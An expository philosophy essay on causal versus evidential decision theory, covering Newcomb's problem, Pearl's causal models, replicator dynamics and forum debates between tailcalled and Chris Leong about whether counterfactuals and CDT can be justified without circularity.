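# Can natural selection justify causal decision theory?

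## Causal decision theory, counterfactuals and natural selection

Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that a rational agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. An agent here is a person, an animal or anything else that picks one act out of several. CDT's main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), holds that a rational agent chooses the act that, once taken, is the best evidence of a good outcome. The two theories agree about most ordinary choices, and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about the cases where they disagree.

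An agent using causal decision theory (CDT) has to compare what would happen under each act available to it, though it will perform only one. Arguing that agents would do better with CDT seems to require the same kind of comparison, so some people think this defence is circular. One reply is to stop recommending CDT and instead explain why agents use it: those that decided causally replicated more, so they became common.

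### Expected utility and the two formulas

A decision procedure is the rule or process by which an agent turns its beliefs and aims into an act. It can be as simple as "always take the left-hand path" or as careful as weighing every option. Decision theorists usually start with the procedure of calculating each act's expected utility and choosing the act with the highest. Utility is a number that represents how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability given the act.

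The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If she takes it, she stays dry but encumbered, an outcome worth 5 to her whatever the weather. If she leaves it, she gets wet if it rains (worth 0) and stays dry and unencumbered if it doesn't (worth 10). Leaving it is therefore worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, which is less than 5, so she should take it.

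Umbrellas have no influence on the weather, so in this case nobody has to ask what "probability given the act" means. Elsewhere it matters a good deal. Consider the student in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, who reasons that if he is going to pass his exam then studying is wasted effort, and if he is going to fail it then studying is wasted effort too, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to ignore the fact that studying raises his chance of passing. The probabilities have to be able to change with the act, and EDT and CDT differ over how:

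EDT value of A = Σ P(S | A) × U(A & S)

CDT value of A = Σ P(A > S) × U(A & S)

In both lines, the sum is over the possible states of the world, S, and U(A & S) is the utility of doing A when the world is in state S. The lines differ only in the probability they use. P(S | A) is the ordinary conditional probability, P(S & A) / P(A). Among the possibilities in which the agent does A, it is the share in which S also holds. P(A > S) is the probability of the conditional "if the agent did A, S would hold". EDT therefore counts everything that the act is a sign of, while CDT counts only what the act would bring about or leave in place.

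Robert Stalnaker suggested the CDT formula in a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. Lewis and Brian Skyrms later wrote versions that don't use "if … would". Lewis's version starts from a list of hypotheses, K, about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does, and averages U(A & K) over them, weighting each by its unconditional probability P(K). This avoids some technical problems (there may be no fact about how a coin would have landed if nobody tossed it), but it still relies on causation, which is now in the hypotheses instead of the probabilities.

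### Counterfactuals and interventions

A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen, or would have happened, if something were different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates what is special about such claims with a well-known pair of sentences. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, since somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a counterfactual, and as far as anyone knows it is false.

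Causation and counterfactuals are closely connected. On one natural analysis, Suzy's rock broke the window because the window wouldn't have shattered if she hadn't thrown it. Billy was tying his shoes at the time, but the window would have shattered even if he hadn't been, so his tying them wasn't a cause. Philosophers now mostly agree that this simple analysis fails (Billy might have been waiting to throw if Suzy didn't), but also that any better analysis of causation has to account for its connection with counterfactuals. Gallow points out in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the earliest versions of CDT used counterfactuals and barely mentioned causation.

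The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave this way of thinking a precise form. His causal models consist of variables and, for each variable, a rule that fixes its value from its direct causes. An intervention sets one variable from outside, overriding that variable's usual rule and leaving every other rule alone. Pearl writes P(M | do(B)) for the probability of M after an intervention that brings about B, and P(M | B) for the probability of M after somebody has merely observed B.

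An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) shows how much the two can differ. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency, which she can't feel. It tends to make her eat a banana on the way to work and get a terrible migraine later. Eating bananas has no effect on her migraines. She is deficient on 20% of mornings. When she is deficient, she has a 90% chance of eating a banana and a 90% chance of getting a migraine. When she isn't, both chances are 10%. Eating a banana has a utility of 1 for her, and a migraine has a utility of −20.

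Out of a hundred typical mornings, Cheryl eats a banana on 26, and she is deficient on 18 of those. About 17 of the 26 mornings with a banana end in a migraine (65%), compared with only about 9 of the 74 without one (12%). Eating a banana is therefore evidence that she will get a migraine, so under the simplest form of EDT she should avoid bananas.

Suppose that something outside the usual pattern, such as a coin toss, determines whether Cheryl eats a banana. The deficiency no longer affects whether she eats one, so her eating one is no longer evidence about whether she has it. Her chance of a migraine is 26% whether she eats one or not. Under CDT, Cheryl treats her choice as an intervention of this kind.

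| | Migraine risk, by observation | EDT value | Migraine risk, by intervention | CDT value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the banana | 65% | −12 | 26% | −4.2 |
| Leave it | 12% | −2.4 | 26% | −5.2 |

Many people find it obvious that Cheryl should enjoy the banana, as CDT advises. But the case against EDT is weaker than the table suggests. If Cheryl knows that she is deciding deliberately, and that her deliberate decisions don't depend on her potassium, then her beliefs already exclude the correlation, and EDT gives the same advice as CDT. Huw Price defended EDT along roughly these lines in 1986.

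*Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* sets out CDT as a step-by-step decision procedure. The agent finds its own act in a causal model, sets the act to each option in turn, computes the expected payoffs, and takes the option with the highest. Pearl distinguishes interventions that somebody actually performs from counterfactuals, which concern hypothetical ones. An agent following the procedure must also consider hypothetical interventions, because it will perform only one of those it compares. When Cheryl eats her banana, for example, the −5.2 is the expected payoff of an option she doesn't take.

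### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which EDT and CDT disagree is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing and left it empty otherwise. She predicts correctly for 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, and the agent knows all of this.

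| | She expected one-boxing | She expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For simplicity, let a dollar be worth one unit of utility. By the EDT formula, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore favours one-boxing, and with these prizes it does so whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

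CDT starts from the fact that the agent's choice can't change whether the million is already in the box. Let x be the agent's probability that it is. If the agent took one box, it could expect x × $1,000,000. If it took both, it could expect x × $1,001,000 + (1 − x) × $1,000, which equals x × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore better by $1,000 whatever x is, even if the predictor never makes a mistake.

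One-boxers nevertheless end up with more money on average. Defenders of CDT accept this, but reply that the problem is an odd case that rewards irrationality. Both sides can say that their agents do better because they mean different things by "better". One-boxers compare how agents of each kind actually fare, while two-boxers compare how the same agent would fare under each choice, given what is already in the boxes.

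The structure of Newcomb's problem also appears in more ordinary cases, such as some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are psychological twins who know they think alike but have no contact. Each player's cooperation is then strong evidence that the other cooperates, but doesn't cause it. With payoffs of the right size, EDT recommends cooperating and CDT recommends defecting. Cases like this matter for any argument from natural selection, because where EDT and CDT lead to the same act, an agent's number of offspring can't depend on which it follows, unless one procedure takes more resources to run.

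### Natural selection

On the usual textbook account, evolution by natural selection needs three conditions, and the biologist Richard Lewontin gave a standard statement of them in 1978. Individuals differ from one another. The differences are to some degree heritable, so offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others. Different variants leave different numbers of offspring. One of Darwin's illustrations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* repeats, is a population of wolves in which some have longer legs. The longer-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they have more cubs, and the cubs have long legs too. Biologists and philosophers have found counterexamples to Lewontin's conditions. For instance, some populations meet all three but don't change, because selection holds several variants in balance. The conditions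 are still good enough for the purposes of this section.

A simple equation describes how the share of each type changes from one generation to the next. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) it takes this form, the discrete version of what theorists call the replicator dynamics:

next share of a type = present share × (fitness of the type ÷ average fitness of the population)

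A type's share of the population grows if its fitness is above average and shrinks if it is below. Suppose long-legged wolves leave 3 offspring each and short-legged wolves leave 2, each type breeds true, and the long-legged type starts at 10% of the population. Average fitness is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1, so the long-legged share in the next generation is 0.1 × 3 ÷ 2.1, or about 14%. A generation later it is 20%. It passes one half in the sixth generation and 99% before the twentieth. The equation uses only each type's share and fitness, so it applies equally to two decision procedures that parents pass on to their young.

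"Fitness" can mean either the number of offspring that members of a type actually had or the number they would be expected to have given their traits and surroundings. In a small population these can differ a lot because of chance events, such as lightning killing a healthy wolf. A type may then spread by luck alone, which biologists call drift. The replicator equation normally uses the expected number.

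The equation also compares types only with others in the same population, so a procedure can become common without being good for those who end up with it. In the wolf example fitness stayed fixed, but it often depends on who else is in the population. If cooperators and defectors meet at random and play the Prisoner's Dilemma, with their payoffs adding to their fitness, defectors always have above-average fitness and take over. Every member of the final population is then worse off than the members of a population of cooperators.

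### What agents should do and what became common

"You should decide causally" is a prescriptive claim, so anyone who makes it needs to give a reason why an agent should use that procedure. "Causal decision-makers became common" is a descriptive claim, and explaining how that happened doesn't involve claiming that anyone ought to decide that way.

Decision theorists are used to separating how people choose from how they should choose, partly because people often depart from expected utility. The economist Maurice Allais described the most famous departure in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But when offered an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, the same people often choose the chance of $5 million. No assignment of utilities to the three outcomes makes both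 choices maximise expected utility. *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which 17 of 29 subjects chose this way. This pattern counts heavily against expected utility as an account of how people choose, though many theorists still hold that people should maximise it.

Descriptive claims can also be weak, that agents behave as if they attached probabilities and utilities to outcomes and picked the best act, or strong, that they really do so. The same distinction applies to CDT. If an animal keeps eating a harmless fruit that happens to ripen in the fever season, its behaviour fits CDT whether or not it has ever mentally represented an alternative. So "causal decision-makers became common" might be about what goes on in animals' heads, or only about as-if behaviour, which fits the theory whatever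 produces it.

Even if the descriptive claim is true in one of these forms, an agent that learns of it can still ask whether to decide causally tomorrow. And if the explanation is that causal decision-makers had more offspring because of how they decided, it may reintroduce a counterfactual about how they would have fared had they decided otherwise. Can anyone explain the spread of CDT without counterfactuals, and would that explanation give an agent any reason to follow CDT?

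## The view that causal decision theory is recommended because it does better

The oldest argument that agents do better with CDT is about single acts. One act dominates another if it leads to a better outcome in every possible state of the world, and choosing a dominated act seems irrational. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing dominates one-boxing, since it yields $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque box.

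Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes a version of Newcomb's problem by the philosopher James Joyce that makes the causal argument hard to resist. On Monday a psychologist stops a woman on her way to the bank and offers her a $1,000 bill. The previous Friday he put $1,000,000 into her account if he predicted that she would refuse the bill, and nothing if he predicted that she would accept. Her balance is already fixed, so if she refuses the bill she will have $1,000 less than if she accepts it.

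But dominance arguments work only if the states are independent of the acts. The student who decided not to study also reasoned by dominance, and his argument fails because whether he passes depends on what he does. Causal decision theorists require that the acts have no causal influence on the states, which is true in Newcomb's problem. Evidential decision theorists require that the acts provide no evidence about the states, which is false in Newcomb's problem, so they have no need to accept the dominance argument there.

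Another argument concerns information. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells considers a variant in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. An agent following CDT looks, then takes both boxes whatever she sees. An agent following EDT knows that she would also take both boxes if she looked, and that taking both is a sign that the opaque box is empty. If the predictor is 90% accurate, she expects $101,000 if she looks and $900,000 if she doesn't, so she would pay up to $799,000 not to look. This looks bad for EDT, although Wells grants that agents who pay a small fee still end up richer on average than those who follow CDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites a 2024 proof by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information.

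### Which program to deploy

A more ambitious argument compares whole decision procedures. The forum writer tailcalled (2022) made it in *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, a reply to Chris Leong. Leong had defended a circular justification of counterfactuals, and tailcalled thought part of it could be less circular.

Someone is about to deploy a program and treats the future of the world as a function of the code she enters. She has a single decision to make, about the code. The program will later face many decisions of its own, about what to output. The argument then runs as follows:

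1. She has two candidates, F and G. They produce the same outputs from the same inputs, except in some situations where F picks the act that CDT recommends and G picks something else.
2. The programs affect the world only through their outputs, so her choice between them makes a difference only in those situations.
3. In each of those situations, CDT's act is the one whose effects have the highest expected utility.
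4. She should therefore expect a better result from F.

tailcalled gives only a sketch, but if the situations don't affect one another, it amounts to a simple sum:

gain from F = Σ P(s) × (expected utility of CDT's act in s − expected utility of G's act in s)

The sum is over the situations s in which the programs differ. No term can be negative, and a term is positive whenever the situation might arise and the acts aren't tied. Suppose a machine makes Cheryl's breakfast. F serves a banana every morning, while G leaves it out on 100 mornings a year because bananas are a sign of migraines. By CDT's formula, each banana adds 1 unit of utility, so F gains 100 more units a year than G.

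This shows only that the best program acts as if it followed CDT. As tailcalled says in a footnote, it might follow some other theory that gives the same results. This concession matters because the breakfast machine's output doesn't depend on Cheryl's potassium, so a program that used EDT and knew this about itself would serve the banana too. Isolating the program from everything except its inputs and outputs removes most of the cases in which CDT and EDT disagree.

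tailcalled lists three assumptions and calls none of them realistic. The one about isolation fails if other people can read the code, for example because it is in a public repository. Newcomb's predictor could then study it before filling the box, and a program that one-boxes would win far more on average than one that two-boxes. Here the deployer's choice of code does influence the prediction, so if she follows CDT herself, she will deploy the program that one-boxes. tailcalled expects that some variant of CDT could handle leaks of this kind, but doesn't say what it would be.

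Another assumption is that computation is unlimited. Applying CDT exactly means working out the effects of every available act, and no real program can do that. If a program spends more time reasoning causally about one decision, it has less time for the rest, so there may be no two programs that differ only in how often they follow CDT. A crude rule that gives an answer quickly may also do better than a causal calculation that finishes too late.

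The remaining assumption is that the deployer cares only about the consequences of deploying the program. She might also want it to keep its promises even when breaking them would do slightly more good, or to reason in a way that she can check. The argument also requires the program's utilities and probabilities to match hers, which tailcalled leaves implicit. If the program aims to increase sales and she wants satisfied customers, making it better at choosing effective acts could lead to outcomes she considers worse.

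Still, anyone who accepts the argument's assumptions, and accepts that she can influence the world by choosing a program, can draw a conclusion from that one choice about every decision the program will ever make.

### Two ways of keeping score

Outside those assumptions, whether CDT "does better" depends on how we measure success. Suppose 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers each face Newcomb's problem once, and the predictor is right about exactly 99 in each group.

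Ninety-nine of the one-boxers win $1,000,000 and one wins nothing. Ninety-nine of the two-boxers win $1,000 and one wins $1,001,000. The table shows how these results compare on each side's measure of "better".

| | Average winnings | Average if they had chosen the other way, with the same box contents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 one-boxers | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| 100 two-boxers | $11,000 | $10,000 |

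Both sides can accept every number in the table. One-boxers won $979,000 more on average than two-boxers, but every one-boxer would have won $1,000 more by two-boxing, and every two-boxer would have won $1,000 less by one-boxing.

One-boxers sometimes point to their higher average winnings and ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Gibbard and Harper replied in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) that the problem rewards irrationality. Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), and added that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to be had when they chose. He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since one-boxing doesn't cause the money to be there.

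Lewis then concluded that one-boxers don't have to accept this reply. Suppose the predictor instead announces that she will leave the million only for people she expects to make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. If that choice is one-boxing, one-boxing becomes an excellent sign of the million, so EDT recommends it and it isn't irrational after all. The same happens if the choice is two-boxing. If EDT ranks the two acts equally, neither is irrational, so she never leaves the million. But then two-boxing is better by $1,000, so the acts aren't equal. Her policy is therefore impossible to carry out, at least if people know about it.

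Followers of EDT can't foresee that a choice that is irrational by their own standard will make them rich. They can consistently count foreseeable poverty against a theory, and two-boxers can just as consistently deny that it counts. Lewis, himself a two-boxer, called this a standoff.

Some one-boxers also object to the word "irrationality". Yudkowsky writes in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that the predictor pays people she expects to one-box, whatever their reasoning. Greene agrees that she isn't rewarding irrationality as such, and thinks causal decision theorists should simply admit that rational agents sometimes end up worse off.

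### Equal opportunities

Wells defends the causal side with a case about eye colour. An observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she judges that the agent has blue eyes, and otherwise leaves it empty. Blue, who has blue eyes, always one-boxes, and Green, who has green eyes, always two-boxes. Blue makes about a million a month and Green about a thousand, but nobody would infer that Blue decides well, because Blue could have had another $1,000 every month by two-boxing. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is the same, except that the predictor looks for a property of the brain that one-boxers tend to have. A comparison of winnings tells us about rationality only if the agents had equal opportunities to win.

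The analogy is good for an agent who is already in front of the boxes, but less good for one who hears about the brain scan a year in advance. She might change what the scan finds by training herself to one-box, but she can't turn her eyes blue by training.

Wells goes on to construct a problem in which opportunities are equal and CDT still comes out ahead. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, buy it for $3,000. A predictor has forecast which she will do, and has set a light accordingly:

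- If the box contains the cheque and the predictor expected her to take it for free, the light is on.
- If the box contains the invoice and the predictor expected her to buy it, the light is off.
- Otherwise, a second coin toss decides.

The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose that the predictor is never wrong and that an agent following EDT sees the light on. If she buys the box, it must contain the cheque, so she gains $3,000. If she takes it for free, there is a one-in-three chance that it contains the invoice, and her average gain is only about $2,667. So she buys it. She also buys it when the light is off, because she expects to lose about $3,667 if she buys it and $4,000 if she takes it for free. But buying the box whatever the light shows loses $2,000 a round on average. Because she foresees this, she pays $2,000 not to look,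 takes the box for free and loses $1,000 a round on average. An agent following CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever it shows and gains $1,000 a round on average.

Both agents take the box for free in the end, so the predictor treats them alike. Here CDT does better both on average winnings and on what each agent could have had with the same box. So one-boxers who rely on average winnings can't assume that EDT always does better on that measure.

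Gallow (2021), in *Riches and Rationality*, tries to keep a link between rationality and long-run riches that favours causal decision theory. In his dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, the two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth that agents create in the long run, which can differ from the wealth they end up with. On that view, a one-boxer's million doesn't count in her favour if it was already in the box.

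### Success-first decision theory

Greene takes the success of agents seriously but doesn't think it vindicates EDT. In a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, EDT and CDT both recommend two-boxing, since the agent can see whether the million is there. Agents who follow either theory therefore tend to find an empty box, while those who follow a theory that recommends one-boxing even in this case tend to get the million.

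Greene proposes that decision theorists work like scientists testing a drug, but use thought experiments instead of trials. They vary one thing, hold fixed whatever it can't affect, and compare the results. In Newcomb's problem they can vary the act or the decision theory. If they vary the act, the contents of the boxes stay the same and two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If they vary the theory, and the predictor makes her forecasts after the agents have adopted their theories, agents whose theory recommends one-boxing earn almost $1 million more.

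Because both experiments measure effects, Greene's view differs from EDT in medical cases. Suppose that a lesion causes both a liking for cigarettes and lung cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. Neither the agent's act nor her decision theory can affect whether she has the lesion, so following a theory that recommends against smoking would only deprive her of the pleasure of smoking. Greene agrees with CDT about this case and with EDT about the original Newcomb's problem.

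In Greene's fair test under idealised conditions, the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited powers of calculation, and nobody rewards or punishes them simply for the theory they use. If a demon killed everyone who used CDT, that would be no more evidence against the theory than poisoning the treated patients would be evidence against a flu drug.

Greene calls theories that aim to pass tests like these "success-first", but none that Greene examines passes all of them. Edward McClennen's agents stick to plans they have resolved to follow, which helps only if they hear about the prediction before the predictor makes it. Christopher Meacham's agents follow the strategy they would have chosen before they had any evidence, when they wouldn't have known whether the prediction had already happened. Greene calculates that, with a near-perfect predictor and the usual prizes, they should two-box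 if the chance that the prediction is still to come is below 0.001.

Greene's test is also limited when the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, because nothing the agent adopts can then affect the forecast. Greene says that comparing one-boxers with two-boxers in this case measures the success of whatever generated the agents, not the agents' rationality. Natural selection generates agents, so this matters for any attempt to recommend a decision theory on the basis of reproductive success.

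### Acts and procedures

Much of the dispute comes from confusing the question of which act is rational with the question of which procedure is worth adopting or building into an agent. In Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, a man can save himself from ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and he is certain that nothing like this will happen to him again. Schwarz thinks the man should obviously pay. But if the blackmailer is good at predicting who pays, the man would have been better off being someone who refuses, because he would probably never have been threatened.

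The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of causal decision theory on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before facing Newcomb's problem, even though one-boxing itself remains irrational. Having the disposition causes the million to be put in the box, whereas the act comes too late to affect what is there.

David Gauthier rejected this split. In Greene's formulation of Gauthier's proposal, an agent should carry out a plan if following it maximised expected utility at some earlier time. On this view, the man should refuse to pay and face ruin if refusing was once the best plan. Derek Parfit argued against Gauthier for years, and in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) he returned to Gauthier's claim that acting morally can be rational even when we know it to be worse for us. The split between acts and procedures is still the more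 common position. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of the volume that contains Greene's paper, reports that most of the contributors apply rationality primarily to choices, not dispositions.

If the two questions are separate, "CDT does better" can be true of acts but false of procedures. An engineer who follows CDT will sometimes build an agent that doesn't, as the deployer with the public code did. Schwarz points out that she may also be able to leave the agent's decision theory alone and change what it cares about. If each of two twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma cares as much about the other's prison sentence as about her own, CDT tells both to cooperate. If the blackmailed man is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission, CDT tells him to refuse. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build an agent that follows CDT and cares about others. It would still two-box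 in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations almost never arise. So when one kind of agent outperforms another, the reason may be its aims rather than its decision theory.

### Does the ranking presuppose a decision theory?

A commenter on tailcalled's post objected that the argument is circular, because deciding whether one decision theory outperforms another already requires a decision theory. One can test this objection by keeping tailcalled's assumptions and changing only the theory that the deployer uses.

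Suppose that two people who think alike each deploy a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them. The programs run in sealed rooms and nobody can read the code. If both programs stay silent, each person serves one year in prison. If both confess, each person serves five. If only one confesses, its deployer goes free and the other person serves ten. A deployer who follows CDT picks the program that confesses, and one who follows EDT picks the program that stays silent, for the same reasons as the psychological twins. The CDT and EDT deployers have the same aims and information, but they rank the programs in opposite orders.

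So the objection is right about tailcalled's argument. In that argument, the expected result of deploying a program means the result that deploying it would bring about, which is how CDT evaluates a choice. The objection also applies to some arguments on the other side. One version of "why ain'cha rich?" assumes that a rational choice maximises expected return, and Wells points out that expected return, in this sense, is EDT's formula. Greene's experiments require first choosing whether to vary acts or theories, and no experiment can settle that choice.

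Restricting the comparison to fair problems doesn't help either. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend functional decision theory, on which an agent should consider what would happen if the theory itself recommended one act or another. They claim it does at least as well as CDT and EDT in fair problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do best. If it means causal dependence, a defender of CDT will say Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

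The objection goes too far, however, if it means that every ranking is uninformative. If Wells's box came without a predictor or a light, taking it for free would gain $1,000 a round on average and buying it would lose $2,000. Taking it is better according to CDT, EDT and common sense, so a theory that recommended buying it would fail a test that doesn't favour any of its rivals.

A decision theory doesn't always recommend itself. When other people can read the code, a deployer who follows CDT has reason to install something else. That CDT recommends itself under tailcalled's assumptions is therefore a real result, though a circular one. How much it supports CDT depends on how much weight circular support deserves.

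## The view that counterfactuals can only be justified by counterfactuals

Chris Leong thinks that circular support is the best anyone can offer here, because counterfactuals can only be justified by other counterfactuals. He argued for this in *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, the post that tailcalled was answering. In January 2022 he announced a $1000 USD prize for the best post engaging with the idea, and tailcalled won it.

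### Leong's argument

Leong starts by asking why agents don't construct "crazy counterfactuals". Before publishing his post, he could have supposed that the world would explode if he published it. He could also have filled in the future with random events. He thinks people avoid this because counterfactuals are tools, and agents with crazy ones would do worse. But "would do worse" is itself a counterfactual. His argument runs roughly as follows:

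1. People construct counterfactuals, at least in part. Leong finds it absurd to hold, as David Lewis did, that all possible worlds are as real as ours.
2. A reason for constructing them in one way rather than another must therefore be that it is more useful.
3. One way is more useful than another if agents who use it do better across the circumstances they might face.
4. To compare the two, we have to imagine agents using methods they don't actually use, in circumstances that mostly never arise.
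5. To do that, we already need a way of constructing counterfactuals, including a view about which circumstances are possible.
6. So nobody can justify counterfactuals without using counterfactuals.

Someone might try to avoid step 4 by judging the actual world against a fixed standard. Leong replies that producing such a standard would require constructing a world that differs from the actual one.

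Step 5 has the awkward consequence that any agent will reaffirm its own starting point. Suppose an agent thinks the only possible worlds are ours and one with unicorns and fountains of gold. We would expect it to make bad decisions, but we would be relying on our own list of possible worlds. By its own list, agents who share its view choose well and other agents choose badly, except where the difference doesn't matter. Leong accepts this consequence, but thinks a circular justification may still be better than reaching a point where we can offer none.

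The argument treats counterfactuals as a system people adopted because it helps. Leong also considers the possibility that they are built into human thought, in which case we can only "look out through them" and describe what we see. He compares this with Immanuel Kant's view that the mind imposes certain basic concepts on experience. Physicists imagine frictionless balls and mathematicians divide a problem into cases, so it is hard to see how either could start work without considering things that may not be true. Unlike Kant, Leong thinks we can revise these basic concepts in response to evidence, as we revised our ideas of space and time after relativity.

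Step 1 is open to doubt, because Lewis's view isn't the only one on which counterfactuals are about something real. One commenter on the prize announcement pointed out that if the world is indeterministic, only one thing happens but other things really could have happened. Leong reasonably asked in reply what these other things are. If there is an answer, we could justify some counterfactuals by their truth instead of their usefulness, and step 2 would fail, though we would still need a way to find out which ones are true.

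### Why evolution doesn't remove the circle for Leong

Leong also believes that evolution gave us our counterfactuals and shaped them to fit reality. He sees no conflict between this and his main thesis, and told tailcalled not to assume he had to choose between them.

Evolution explains why people have eyes, but an optician still has to use her own eyes to test a patient's. Similarly, an account of how humans came to think counterfactually may be correct even if nobody can defend or fully understand such thinking without using counterfactuals. Leong calls the claim about evolution descriptive, whereas his own aim is to work out what we should do.

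He does allow that evolution might supply a non-circular notion of counterfactuals, if somebody could describe evolution without using them. In *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, tailcalled tries to reduce the circularity by turning the justification into a description of which agents became common.

### Counterfactuals from causal models

Several commenters thought Pearl had already solved the problem. One of them, Zack Davis, described how a program could learn from observation that the weather and a sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet, then use that model to calculate the effects of an intervention. He argued that this isn't circular, since it explains counterfactuals in terms of simpler operations that a computer can carry out.

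Another commenter, Darmani, gave a more detailed version. Suppose it rains on half of all days, the sprinkler comes on exactly when it isn't raining, and either one makes the grass wet. If we disable the sprinkler on a random day, the probability of wet grass is 1/2. But if we first see the sprinkler running, we know it isn't raining, so the probability that the grass would have been wet without the sprinkler is 0. To compute the second probability, a program runs two copies of the model with the same weather and switches the sprinkler off in one of them. It then counts only the runs in which the sprinkler came on in the other copy.

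Leong suspected that the simpler operations contain counterfactuals too. A record that a light switch was on at noon doesn't include the idea that it could have been off, so he wondered whether even a variable makes sense without counterfactuals. He also thought that prediction involves imagining several outcomes, at most one of which will happen. Darmani replied that "prediction" here just means conditional probability, which is one number divided by another.

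Darmani seems right about the computation. The program only needs to run the model and count, and neither step requires the concept of what might have been. Philosophers have also proposed accounts that explain counterfactuals in other terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Tim Maudlin's, which relies on laws of nature, and Boris Kment's, which relies on explanations. These accounts are controversial, but they make it hard to claim that every definition of counterfactuals must be circular.

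Still, the program can give wrong answers if its model is wrong. tailcalled objected to Davis that the patterns of independence in our data don't pick out a single causal structure, and that choosing the variables is a large part of the work. If we only watch a barometer and the weather, for instance, we might conclude that a falling needle causes storms. Our model would wrongly imply that we could prevent a storm by holding the needle up. We can test this by holding needles up, which doesn't require any counterfactuals. But to apply the results to needles that nobody touched, we have to assume that they are similar in the relevant ways to the ones we held.

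Leong's main reason for not accepting Pearl's models as a solution is that they are rooted in CDT, which he rejects because of Newcomb's problem. Under functional decision theory (FDT), but not under CDT, an agent who imagines taking one box should also imagine that the predictor forecast this, because the prediction depends on the same decision procedure as her choice. FDT therefore needs "logical counterfactuals", about what would be true if a program gave an output that it doesn't give, and Leong says that nobody has worked out exactly how to construct them. A defender of CDT will reply that two-boxing is correct, so Newcomb's problem gives us no reason to look for a new kind of counterfactual.

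### A problem for every belief?

Another commenter agreed that there is a circle but denied that it has much to do with counterfactuals. To know which of our beliefs are justified we need a standard, and to justify the standard we have to rely on some of our beliefs. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion. On this view, Davis's account is fine for making decisions, and the circle appears only if we ask what justifies the account.

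Leong replied that counterfactuals are special because they are so basic and appear everywhere. He said that our understanding of chairs doesn't seem circular in quite the same way, though our understanding of probability might be. But memory is just as hard to do without, since anyone who checks whether her memory is reliable has to remember the earlier checks. This suggests that counterfactuals belong to a group of basic tools that we can't test without using, which is close to what the commenter said.

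If so, the circle is neither a special objection to CDT nor special support for it. Someone who follows EDT, for example, can choose between two decision procedures by asking what outcome to expect given that she adopts each of them. For Newcomb's problem, she could consult a record of how actual one-boxers and two-boxers fared. She compares conditional probabilities, P(S | A), and doesn't need to estimate P(A > S), the probability that S would happen if she did A. Step 4 of Leong's argument is therefore false in the strict sense of "counterfactual", because this comparison doesn't use one.

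She does have to treat both procedures as possible, although she will adopt only one. A commenter gave an example of what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose an agent following EDT can take $5 or $10 and is certain that it will take the $5. If A is taking the $10, then P(A) is zero and P(S & A) / P(A) is undefined, so the agent can't calculate what taking the $10 is worth.

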